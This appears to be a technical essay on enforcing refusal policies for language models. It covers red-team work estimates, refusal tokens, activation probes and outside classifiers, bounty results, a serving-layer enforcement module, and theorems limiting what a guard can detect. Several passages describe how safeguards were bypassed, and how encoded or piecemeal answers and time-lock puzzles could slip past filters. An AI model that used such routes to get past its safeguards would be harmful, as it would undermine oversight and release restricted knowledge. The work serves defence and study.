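Suppose, using invented numbers, that there would be 2 serious attempts a year without the assistant and 50 if it had no safeguards. Testers need 100 hours to find a hole, and the developer estimates that this much work would deter all but 5 attempts, so the assistant adds 3 a year. But if a better team could find a hole in 10 hours, perhaps 30 attempts would remain, and the assistant would add 28. The conclusion would change from a small increase in risk to a large one, even though the assistant and its safeguards are the same.

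This method addresses a more practical question than whether a model can ever fail. Its assumptions are also explicit, so a critic can dispute the number of hours or the number of people who would persist. It could justify deploying a hosted model that faces novices with limited patience.

Red-teaming hours are a work factor, so Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about such estimates applies. The hours needed can also fall sharply after release if one person finds a hole and tells others. For open weights, the relevant work is removing the refusals, which a short training run can do. Reported hours may also measure a separate classifier rather than refusal itself. A safety case estimates risk under stated conditions, so it can support a deployment decision but does not meet Anderson's requirement.

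### Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries

Verifying ordinary software now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic, which develops Claude, carried out the project with a partner called Theorem and published the results in October 2026.

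The project began with existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each test needs a harness, a small program that passes the input to the library. A fuzz test that finds no crashes has the same weakness as 10,000 refused requests, because it covers only the inputs it tried. Claude instead proved theorems about every input up to a limit.

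EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 harnesses, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof and hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, which Claude found and fixed.

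These theorems are much narrower than those about seL4. A library could return the wrong answer every time and still satisfy a theorem that it doesn't crash. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the harness serves as the specification, so each proof covers only the calls the harness makes. It suggests that fuzz harnesses may not suit this purpose well. Users must also trust the theorem statements, the model of the processor and operating system, the proof checker, and the machine the checker runs on. The model covers only single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors. But nobody needs to read the proofs, which are typically about 600,000 lines per program, because the checker verifies them.

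In a second project, described in *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and other agents wrote the proofs without help. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on 26,000 trusted lines. Among other things, they establish forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

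In both projects, Anderson's word "small" applies only to the trusted part, which must be short enough to review. The verified program and its proof can be far longer than anyone could read. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the seL4 developers' practice supports their point. The developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended.

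### Whether anyone could prove that a model refuses

No published work appears to have proved anything comparable about the refusals of a full-size language model. To see what it would take, suppose a developer used a classifier *C* to define which prompts are restricted. The theorem might then be:

for every prompt *x* that *C* labels restricted, P(refuse | *x*) ≥ 1 − ε

The main difficulty is that nobody has found a check in a model's weights that every restricted answer must pass. The number of possible prompts is a smaller obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, but Claude's proofs cover all inputs of up to 64 MB, which are vastly more numerous. The proofs can do this because programs have structure. If a program checks the length of an input before copying it into memory, a short argument about that check covers every input at once.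 Training might one day produce models with such a structure, and AI systems that write proofs may be able to use kinds of structure that people would miss.

Even then, the theorem would cover only the prompts that *C* labels as restricted, so the model could answer a dangerous prompt that *C* missed without violating the theorem. The theorem also needs an exact test for refusal, since a model can begin with an apology and then give the restricted answer. These problems would remain even if proofs became easy to produce, and they are separate from the formal limits on what any judge of text can guarantee.

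A developer who trusted *C* enough to use it as the specification could more simply have ordinary software run *C* on each prompt and block those it labels restricted. That software could be short, and developers could verify it with existing methods, as some have already done for engines that evaluate access policies. This would prove that the system enforces every decision *C* makes, without requiring a proof about the language model's weights. Developers would still have to test whether *C* makes the right decisions.

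## Classifiers and probes that decide outside the model

Refusal training leaves the language model both to decide whether to answer and to enforce that decision. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can move either task into other software, because every answer passes through those servers. The smallest change is to have ordinary code act on a signal from the model. A larger change is to add a small classifier that reads the model's activations, or a second model with its own weights.

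### A token that outside code can read

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added two special tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for "refuse" and one for "respond". The work is now history, but it shows the idea in its simplest form. In the training data, the refuse token came before every refusal and the respond token before every other answer, so the model learned to begin each answer with one of them. The provider's code reads the probability of the refuse token before the model writes anything else, and inserts that token if

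P(refuse token | *x*) > *T*

where *T* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The provider can change *T* at any time without retraining the model.

On Llama-3-8B, setting *T* to 0.1 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that resembled prohibited ones from 13.3% to 22.8%. A second version had a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse. Jain and colleagues used it to make the model stricter about two of them, and wrongful refusals barely changed.

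The threshold controls only the token, though, and the model still writes the answer. The model answered in 29 of the 1,048 cases where it had produced a refuse token. It also refused 46 times after a respond token. Many of the 29 answers began with a reasonable disclaimer, such as that the model has no personal opinions. Even so, a real enforcement point would not leave the outcome to the model. The provider's code could prevent such answers by sending a standard refusal whenever the probability exceeds *T*.

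The refuse token also comes before there is any answer to examine. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to produce a warning token at any point in a harmful answer. Their training rewards the warning and penalises other changes to the model's predictions, so the model does not have to learn to refuse. The provider's code monitors the warning's probability throughout the answer and can withhold the text if it passes a threshold, which was 0.001 for two of the models. Xhonneux and colleagues don't think the method applies to people who hold the weights.

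A warning token puts the enforcement point outside the model but leaves the decision point inside, where the same layers produce both the answer and the warning.

### Probes and separate classifiers

An activation probe also moves part of the decision outside the model. It multiplies each number in the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. This is much like measuring how far an activation lies along the refusal direction, except that the probe's weights are trained to separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A prompt can change the activations that the probe reads, but not the probe's weights or threshold.

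A separate classifier has its own weights and reads the text. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a constitution, a set of rules on permitted and prohibited content. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to bypass it, but it used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. A lighter version refused an extra 0.38% of requests and increased compute by 23%. The evidence for the lighter version's robustness came from synthetic tests.

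### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned this system at Anthropic. They found that a classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that is recognisable when the answer is read with the prompt, so they replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and the growing answer together after each batch of tokens, and stops the answer if the score is high enough. The check therefore continues long after the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect.

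To compare the designs, Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A design had a serious failure if one strategy worked on more than five questions. To count, an answer had to contain at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. These rates measure how often testers discovered a failure, not how likely a harmful request is to succeed, because a strategy may keep working once someone has found it.

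The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. If both designs had the same underlying rate, the exchange classifier would still have about a 25% chance of accounting for two or fewer of the 15 failures. Testers also needed longer to defeat the new design on all eight questions. They found four such failures in the older design, after an average of 27 hours, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

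### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it that screens every exchange and passes on only those that look suspicious. A false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can tolerate many of them.

The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage. If the large classifier's cost per exchange is 1, the average is

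1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. Together with a more efficient second-stage model, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single exchange classifier.

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so the whole system can catch no more harmful exchanges than the small first-stage classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their collection.

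In the bounty programme, testers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries to this two-stage version, and no attack worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme found universal attacks on it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system look stronger than it was, which is the danger Anderson saw in relying on tiger teams.

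### The linear probe and its smoothing

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. For each token *t*, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list, **a**ₜ, and calculates a score:

*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

where **w** is the list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A positive score points towards harm and a negative one away from it. The function σ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

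Scores for individual tokens are erratic, and one false alarm is enough to stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 8, the average is −2.3, which means a probability of harm of about 9%, although the high score alone would mean more than 99.9%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%, so steady evidence raises the average more than a single high score does. In use, the system keeps a running average that gradually gives older tokens less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

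Training has a further difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token alike, it would push the probe to report harm before any had appeared. The loss therefore gives each position its own weight:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ × error(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

Here *y* is the label, and the error grows as the probability moves away from it. If a harmful exchange has an average score of −4 at an early position and 2 at a later one, the weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975. The low score at the harmless beginning therefore adds almost nothing to the total error. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the position with the highest score, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

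On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier worked better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes. But nobody had designed the attacks in this collection to get past the probe.

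### Results for the final system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

The table compares the four designs. Cost means the computing cost of the safeguard, with the older pair at 100%.

| Design | Serious failures found | Red-team queries | Failures per million queries | Cost | Real traffic refused |
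|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The final system also has the lowest rate of serious failures, but it received the fewest queries. If its underlying rate were the same as the older pair's, it would still do this well about 15% of the time.

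Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% flag rate, about one request in 2,000, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate includes requests that the system was right to flag. They contrast it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate designs refused a smaller share than the final one. All these rates are low enough for a commercial service.

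Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, and the one serious failure took 30 hours. This measures work factor fairly well by the standards of the field, since the testers had a strong financial motive. But the experts who defeated the two-stage version were outside the bounty programme, and the paper reports no similar attempt on the final system.

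The 30 hours would also matter little once a method became public. Anthropic's draft severity scale for safeguard weaknesses scores the effort needed to use a weakness separately from how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public technique gets the highest score for discoverability, even if it took months to find.

### The classifiers around Fable 5

Anthropic has since relied heavily on outside classifiers. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Classifiers around Fable 5 detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and the system passes those requests to a less capable model. With refusal training alone, Anthropic would have needed two sets of weights or a model that could reliably tell the two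 groups of users apart.

The system card calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the UK government's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards for single questions about software vulnerabilities within a few hours. After about two days, it had extended its method to tasks with several steps, but it did not complete long malicious tasks. The testing period was short and the institute was still adapting its methods, so these times are weak evidence of how Fable 5 compares with other models.

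Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were very strong.

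The provider made this repair quickly by changing the guard. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique, and the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic also says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. It therefore uses a "safety margin", deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous.

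The margin was widest in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which is close to a fail-safe default. This was safer partly because it is easier to recognise that a question is about biology than that it is dangerous, but it made the model much less useful to doctors and students. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, and about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The cybersecurity safeguards were also loosened, and those for the later Fable 5.1 allow some searches for vulnerabilities.

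People can read and edit the constitution, as they can a policy store, but the classifier does not use it when a request arrives. A change takes effect only after another training run, as with PolicyAlign. The advantage is that the provider retrains only a small classifier, not the main model.

### Applying a policy correctly

Even an accurate classifier gives no protection if the software around it fails to run it or ignores its result. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes allowed prohibited answers during their tests. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this part of the problem, adapting the design of Linux's security modules. Its system, LMSM, provides a fixed path from the model's activations to the release of an answer, and a provider can plug in different probes and rules without rebuilding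 that path.

The path is necessary because servers don't handle requests one at a time. They process many users' requests together in a batch, with one row for each request. When one answer is finished, another user's request may take over its row. A careless system could then apply one person's score to another person's answer. LMSM has three duties:

- keep each request's measurements and decisions with that request;
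- carry out every check that the policy requires, and record whether it took place;
- hold back the answer until those checks are complete, then release or refuse it accordingly.

If a measurement is missing, LMSM treats the request as failed and gives the user a fixed refusal. If the answer ends before a check was due, the policy specifies what to do. LMSM therefore fails closed when its own mechanism has a fault, but it releases any answer that triggers no rule.

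Zhang and colleagues distinguish "mediation correctness" (applying the policy as written) from "policy effectiveness" (the policy stopping what it is supposed to stop). A system can have either without the other. It could apply a useless rule perfectly, or attach an excellent probe's results to the wrong users.

To test mediation correctness, the team ran 37,488 requests in changing batches and found no case in which one request received another's data. When they deliberately removed measurements from 416 requests, LMSM refused all of them. They then disabled two precautions by storing information by batch row instead of by request and no longer clearing it when a new request arrived. With the same probes and rules, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the system released 878 responses to harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Ordinary batching caused these failures without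 any clever prompting. The experiment shows how serious such a mistake could be, but not how many commercial services make it.

### How well the policy works

The team measured effectiveness separately, using probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The main policy makes one decision after the model has written 64 tokens. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that includes known attacks, the policy reduced the attack success rate from 39.4% to 3.3%. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests, false refusals rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, or from about 2 requests to about 8. Serving speed fell by less than 4%.

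The measured remaining risk depends on which classifier labels the answers. The figures above come from Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. HarmBench's own classifier put the attack success rate at 50.1% without the policy and 8.4% with it. Both classifiers show a large improvement, but with the policy in place, HarmBench's counts more than twice as many successful attacks as Llama Guard 3.

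This policy also checks nothing after the 64th token. A second policy checks after every token and acts at a median of 14 tokens. It did slightly worse on HarmBench, at 5.5%, and refused 5.2% of the harmless requests. Checking every token gives a probe many more chances to raise a false alarm, so checking more of the output does not necessarily make a policy more effective.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the 64-token policy with Llama Guard 3 used as a filter on finished answers. They labelled the results with a third classifier, WildGuard, so that the filter would not be scored against its own labels. WildJailbreak is another set of adversarial requests.

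| Guard | Harmful answers released, HarmBench | Harmful answers released, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 filter | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Probes, one check at 64 tokens | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The filter caught 60% to 70% of the harmful answers that the probes missed and added few false refusals. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that probes and separate classifiers make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. The advantage might shrink against prompts designed to defeat both at once. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions from existing benchmarks and left attacks adapted to a particular probe for future work.

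### How the designs meet Anderson's requirements

All these designs improve on refusal training, though by different amounts. The table covers the case where the user can reach the model only through the provider's servers.

| Design | Tamperproof | Complete mediation | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special token with an outside threshold | The threshold is safe, but its input comes from the model's own choice of words | Once for a refuse token; throughout the answer for a warning token | The threshold code only |
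| Activation probe | The probe's weights are safe, but a prompt affects the activations | Can cover every token | A short calculation on inputs that nobody can verify |
| Separate classifier | Its weights and activations are separate, but it reads the attacker's text | Can cover the prompt and the growing answer | The surrounding code only |
| LMSM with probes | Requests cannot change the policy | Records whether each required check took place | The release path could be verified; the probes could not |

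Ordinary tampering is much harder when the guard sits outside the model. A user of a hosted service cannot change the threshold, and a separate classifier does not share the activations that produce the answer. Its weights also stay the same when a customer fine-tunes the main model. A probe is less independent, because fine-tuning can alter the activations it was trained on. Either kind of guard can still score a prompt wrongly. Refusal training made such an error hard to distinguish from switching the monitor off. The distinction is clearer here because the monitor still runs and the software still acts on its score.

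LMSM's protection also depends on the software that serves the model. LMSM runs inside that software, and Zhang and colleagues say that it does not have a kernel's isolation or resistance to tampering. They assume that nobody has compromised the serving software, the probes or the policy.

Complete mediation improves the most, because software can hold every answer until a check has finished, and a skipped check is visible in LMSM's records. But each check covers only one exchange or one answer, so a user can still piece together restricted knowledge from permitted answers.

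Verification improves only for the parts that handle scores and release text, and LMSM has so far been tested but not proved correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that when they submitted the same prompt twice under the server's normal settings, LMSM made different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs, because the arithmetic depends slightly on the other requests in the batch. A slower setting removed these differences.

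The scores themselves remain unverified. A linear probe keeps the whole model in the trusted computing base, because the meaning of each probe weight depends on the model that produces the activations. This holds even though the probe alone can look small enough to meet Anderson's size requirement, with only about 188,000 weights and one constant in the 46-layer example. A separate classifier avoids that dependence but adds another neural network that nobody can verify. Both were trained on examples, as refusal was, and theorems about filters suggest that some of their limits will remain however much training improves.

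The text also lacks some of the information needed for a correct decision. In describing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic notes that a legitimate security test and a criminal attack can involve the same work. They differ in who is doing it and with whose permission, which the provider has to establish by other means, such as identity checks and access permissions.

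## What no judge of text can guarantee

A refusing model, a separate classifier and a human reviewer all read a prompt, an answer or both, and decide whether the text reveals restricted knowledge. Tests can measure how often a particular judge is wrong, but they can't show whether a better judge could always be right. Several theorists have tried to settle that question with proofs. Most of their results apply equally to judges inside and outside the model, but one leads to the strongest theoretical argument for leaving the decision to the model itself.

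### Rules about what a program does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form from rules about meaning. A rule about form bans certain words or patterns, and software can check it by searching for them. A rule about meaning might ban instructions for breaking the law, however they are worded.

A provider may want a rule against language models writing harmful programs. Suppose a model writes a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and deletes the user's files if it finds one. The program does harm only if the conjecture is false, so a guard that always judged such programs correctly would have to settle the conjecture. Mathematicians may well settle this one, but the guard has to judge every possible program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will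 ever finish. Rice's theorem extends this result to any rule about what programs compute, provided some programs obey the rule and others break it. Computer scientists call such a rule undecidable.

Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have finite memory and answers have limited length. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard. The comparison is fair, but it rests on experience rather than the theorem.

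### Coded answers and answers in pieces

A further result covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that an encoded forbidden answer is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Suppose a guard reads only the answer, does not know which codes the recipient knows, and permits some texts but not others. For any permitted text *z* and forbidden text *y*, some reversible code turns *y* into *z*. Since *z* could therefore be an encoded *y*, the guard should have forbidden every text it permitted. The guard must permit everything or nothing.

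This proves less than it seems to. Its standard would forbid even a weather report, which might mean something else in somebody's code. In practice, the user has to choose the code before seeing the answer, and the model has to apply it accurately. Models often failed at such tasks in 2023 but are much better at them now, so the assumption that they can do this has become easier to accept. The proof also applies only to guards that see the answer without the prompt, as Glukhov and colleagues say. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both, so the proof does not cover it.

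They also show how permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, as the two salary averages did. In general form,

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, … *e*ₙ)

where *w* is the forbidden text, each *e* is a permitted piece and *S* is the way to put the pieces together. In the extreme case, a guard that permits only two different answers still lets each answer carry one bit of information, as in a game of twenty questions. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations.

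How much restricted knowledge a user can assemble from permitted answers depends on what the user already knows. A model that supplies single letters discloses nothing, even though every text consists of letters, because the user would need to know the text to put them in order. Permitted answers that are useless to a novice could therefore be dangerous when given to a specialist who lacks only one or two pieces.

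Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem and not just a machine-learning one. Better classifiers can make attacks harder, but they don't solve the problem completely. Security engineers have long handled such problems by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do, so that safety depends less on judging every text correctly. A provider could also allow only prompts and answers from an approved list and check every combination in advance, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

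### When an exact guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a precise condition for when a perfect guard is possible. They use four definitions:

- A generator is a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into an answer. It is full if, with the right prompt and seed, it can produce any finite string of characters.
- A policy is a set *B* of forbidden strings.
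- A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and always either blocks the answer or passes it.
- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden answer, permissive if it passes every permitted answer, and exact if it does both.

It is easy to build a sound guard, which can block everything, or a permissive one, which can pass everything. The theorem, published in November 2026, concerns guards that are both:

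for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable

*B* is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given string belongs to *B*.

If an algorithm decides *B*, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. They try prompts and seeds in a fixed order until the generator produces *w*, which must happen eventually because the generator is full. They then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it. The guard's verdict is correct because the guard is exact, so the search and the guard together decide *B*.

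If *B* is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a table and obtain an exact guard, which would decide *B*. A sound guard must therefore block infinitely many permitted answers. A guard that makes random choices still misjudges some answer at least half the time.

None of this depends on how the guard works, so it also applies if the guard is a language model. Amer and colleagues prove a related result about models that never produce forbidden text and so need no guard. If no algorithm can list all the permitted strings, such a model must leave out infinitely many of them. Even a model that monitored itself perfectly would then have to withhold permitted answers.

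### Banned phrases and harmful effects

Whether an answer contains a banned phrase is decidable, since software can check by scanning the answer once. But a list of banned phrases describes restricted knowledge poorly, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Policies about effects are closer to what a provider wants, but Amer and colleagues show that several of them are undecidable.

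| Policy | Can a guard be exact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block any answer with a banned phrase | Yes | One pass through the text is enough |
| Block every false statement of arithmetic and no true one | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Block programs that take a harmful action when run | No | A version of Rice's theorem |
| The same, for programs sure to finish within a known number of steps | Yes | The guard can run them and see |
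| Block messages that lead an idealised reader to a harmful action | No | The reader would carry out any program |
| Any policy, for answers up to a fixed length | Yes, in principle | The forbidden answers form a finite list |

The idealised reader carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person does this, and Amer and colleagues say the result is "not a theorem about persuasion". They have not proved that a policy such as "Do not give meaningful help towards a biological weapon" is undecidable. The theorem applies only to sets of strings, and the policy doesn't define one until someone specifies exactly which texts it forbids.

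The last row of the table matters most for real systems. A real model stops at some maximum length, so it is not full and the theorem does not cover it. In principle, its guard could check answers against a complete list of forbidden ones, but if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can compile that list correctly for every maximum length. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfect guardrails, but it does not show that any particular product's guardrails must be imperfect.

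The theorem also implies nothing about average error, because it counts strings and not how often they occur. Amer and colleagues prove that a guard with low average error exists for every policy. For any pattern of use, some finite set of answers covers more than 99.9% of what the model produces. A guard could pass the permitted answers in that set and block everything else. It would never release a forbidden answer, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. No general method can build such a guard when the policy is undecidable, but the theorem is not evidence that existing guards work badly.

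As with refusal rates, a low average does not protect against someone who looks for the exceptions, and Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss. If adversaries make a share α of all requests, each obtains a forbidden answer with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ, then

expected loss per request ≥ α × σ × λ

If one request in 100,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds 10% of the time, one request in a million causes the loss, however well the guard works for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy state a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and adversary, rather than require that a system "never" reveal something. They add that blocking more answers is not necessarily safer, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

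### What a monitor can enforce by watching actions

A monitor that watches a program run and can stop it before each action can guarantee more than a guard that only reads the program's text. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting certain files, the monitor stops the program whenever its next action is on the list. Amer and colleagues prove that this monitor is exact, even though no guard could always tell from the text whether the program would ever attempt such an action. The monitor must be able to see and prevent every action.

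This advantage disappears when the forbidden action is delivering a text. The monitor can block delivery, but it must first determine whether the text is forbidden, which is the guard's original problem. Exact enforcement is therefore more realistic for an agent's tool use than for a chatbot's answers about biology.

These results build on a theorem from 2000. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule, a class that includes reference monitors. Such a mechanism knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The argument has three steps:

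1. The monitor sees a single run of the program, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
2. The program might stop at any time, so the monitor cannot allow a violation in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. The monitor has to act at some point, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

However, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it cannot stop time.

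Access control is a safety property because violating it means performing a forbidden operation, but rules about what people can infer are not safety properties. Suppose a company's assistant declines to discuss mergers only when the company is planning one. An employee who asks and is refused learns that a merger is planned. Nothing in that conversation looks wrong by itself, since the refusal reveals the secret only because the assistant would have answered differently if there were no merger. The confidentiality proof for seL4 compares two possible states of the machine for the same reason.

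A monitor can still prevent this leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as never discussing mergers. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop information flow generally work this way. But such a rule also makes the assistant withhold harmless answers.

### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

Unlike the proofs so far, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer a judge inside the model to one outside it. The paper considers a filter that reads prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. Many commercial filters are much smaller than their models, because a filter of the same size would add a lot of cost and delay. The paper's filter may have learned from the model's answers to many prompts, but it cannot see inside the model.

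The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the original version, from 1996, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The creator has a shortcut because they know the two primes, *p* and *q*, whose product is *n*. They can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and reaches 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 24, which leaves 16, and calculates 2¹⁶ mod 35, which is also 16. In a real puzzle the primes are enormous, so the solver cannot find them and has to do all the squaring.

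In their proof, Ball and colleagues start with a program that writes innocent prompts by making random choices. They replace its random numbers with a puzzle and a harmful instruction that can only be decrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the resulting prompt looks like an innocent one. They then build a model that recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. It must either let the instruction through or block innocent prompts too.

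This works only if the filter is far weaker than the model. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were a trillion, the filter would have only about a million steps. The theorem also assumes that no one can find a general shortcut for solving the puzzle. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break the 1996 version of the puzzle. Newer puzzles may avoid that weakness, but the 2025 proof relies on the 1996 version.

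Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates it in a more general framework. In the theorem, the harm becomes apparent only after whoever or whatever uses the answer runs a very long computation. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is easy if the harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore less relevant to much restricted knowledge, because instructions that a novice can follow immediately don't require a long computation.

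### The case for judgment inside the model

Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Working out what a user is really asking for may take as much computation as answering the prompt. A filter that uses little computation cannot work this out, but the model must do so to comply. Once it has identified the harmful instruction, it could refuse.

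This argument is stronger than the observation that a model has to understand a request anyway, because it also explains why better training might not make an outside filter sufficient. Training can help a filter use its time better, but it can't supply the computation the puzzle requires.

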